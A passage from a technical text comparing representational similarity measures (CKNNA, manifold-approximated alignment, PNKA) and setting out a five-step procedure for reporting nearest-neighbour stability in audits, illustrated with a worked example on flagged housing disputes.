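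CKNNA, which Huh and colleagues introduced in 2024, restricts CKA to shared neighbours. For each case, it finds the cases that are among the k nearest in both networks, multiplies the two networks' centred similarities for each of them, and adds up the products. It then divides by a scale factor so that a network compared with itself scores 1. If cases are about equally similar to all their neighbours, CKNNA is roughly the neighbour overlap. If the similarities vary, losing a very similar neighbour lowers the score more than losing a less similar one.

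A score restricted to neighbours can still miss small differences in meaning. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Yoon, Yue and Kim, 2025) compared image vectors with the vectors of correct captions, unrelated captions, and captions with one wrong detail, such as the colour of a ball. CKNNA with k = 10 gave the slightly wrong captions almost the same score as the correct ones, and so did CKA and SVCCA. This is probably because a caption with one wrong detail still has much the same neighbours, unless the pool contains other captions that differ only in that detail. For the same reason, a network that ignores whether the heating was broken for a day or a month could still score well if the pool contains few disputes about heating.

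Islam and colleagues designed manifold-approximated alignment to adapt to how crowded each part of the map is. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each case, keep only its k nearest neighbours. The nearest gets a similarity of 1, the others get less as their distance grows, and all remaining cases get 0.
2. Choose how quickly the similarity falls separately for each case, so that the similarities in every row add up to the same total, c.
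3. Compare the two tables as in CKA, but subtract only the row averages.

If K and L are the two tables, the constant row total gives

alignment = (ΣKL − c²) / √((ΣK² − c²)(ΣL² − c²)),

where each sum covers all entries and KL multiplies matching entries. Only shared neighbours contribute to ΣKL.

In one test, Islam and colleagues placed 500 points on five concentric rings and merged the rings one by one, which should lower the similarity to the original each time. Manifold-approximated alignment fell as expected at every k they tried. A simpler version of CKA that also keeps only the k nearest neighbours did so only when k was small, and CKA with the median width failed. On the benchmark images, manifold-approximated alignment was only slightly better than the simpler measure. It is still a single average, so it can hide differences in a subgroup. It also doesn't measure the share of neighbours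 in common, because it changes when shared neighbours move closer or farther away.

PNKA gives each case its own score. In *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023), Kolling, Speicher and colleagues calculate it as the cosine similarity between the case's rows in the two networks' tables of dot products. They compared pairs of ResNet-18 image networks that differed only in their random initialization. Most of the 10,000 test images scored high, in line with the high CKA usual for such pairs, but about 710 scored below 0.85. The networks disagreed most often about the class of the low-scoring images. Images with higher scores also tended to have more of the same neighbours in both networks.

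PNKA can therefore show which cases changed when a global index is high. But each row covers the whole pool, so a case's score does not necessarily reflect agreement about its nearest neighbours. In the ten-topic example, a typical housing dispute gets a PNKA of 0.97, because both networks place it close to other housing disputes and far from the rest. An auditor who relied on PNKA would find nothing wrong with any case, although each keeps only about one in ten of its nearest neighbours between the two networks.

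### A stability report

An auditor whose findings depend on neighbours can report their stability in five steps.

1. **Obtain several versions.** Retrain the embedding network with different seeds if possible. Five versions give ten pairs to compare. For a commercial model, the auditor can collect the versions the provider offers and reword the cases as a partial substitute for new seeds.
2. **Fix the pool and k.** Use the same pool, k, distance, input text and search method for every version. If the pool is large, search all of it for a random sample of cases. With 500 sampled cases, an estimate that 10 per cent of cases are unstable has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.
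3. **Report the overlap of individual cases.** Give the distribution as well as the mean, next to the chance level and the seed baseline. Break it down by any subgroup that matters to the audit.
4. **List the cases with small margins.** Compare each case's margin with how much distances change between seeds.
5. **Count the findings that change.** Repeat the audit's calculations with each version's neighbours.

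Suppose an auditor replaces network A with B and compares the ten nearest neighbours each network gives for 1,000 disputes. The mean overlap is 0.70, but a tenth of the disputes have an overlap of only 0.1. The auditor flags any dispute when fewer than seven of its ten neighbours share its verdict. As in the previous section, 70 per cent of the disputes around each dispute share its verdict, and neighbours found by only one network are independent draws.

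| Overlap | Number of disputes | Disputes whose flag appears or disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 600 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 43% |

In total, about 215 disputes gain or lose a flag. If every dispute had the mean overlap of 0.70, the number would be about 223, so the mean predicts the total well. But the mean does not show that disputes in the worst tenth are more than twice as likely as the others to gain or lose a flag. If those 100 disputes all came from tenants, or from people writing in a second language, the audit would be much less reliable for that group than the mean suggests.

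Chance would not explain the low overlaps. If each neighbour independently had a 70 per cent chance of being kept, only about one dispute in 7,000 would keep fewer than two of its ten neighbours. Choosing ten neighbours at random from a topic of 100 disputes would also give an overlap of about 0.1, so the networks may agree on little beyond the topic for these disputes.

The seed baseline helps identify the cause. If the same 100 disputes have an overlap of 0.75 between two seeds of network A, the switch to B probably caused the losses. If their overlap between seeds is also 0.1, these disputes never had stable neighbours, and the old findings about them were already unreliable.

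The list of small margins shows where a different k might help. For the tenant with the broken heating, for example, the margin was much wider at k = 5 than at k = 3. The auditor should choose k before looking at the verdicts, so that they can't pick whichever k gives the result they prefer.

To count changed findings, the auditor needs new verdicts from the audited model only for neighbours that don't have one yet. In the example, each network flags about 350 disputes, and they share about 243. The auditor can report those 243 as findings that hold under both networks, and list the roughly 107 flagged only by A and the roughly 107 flagged only by B separately for human review.
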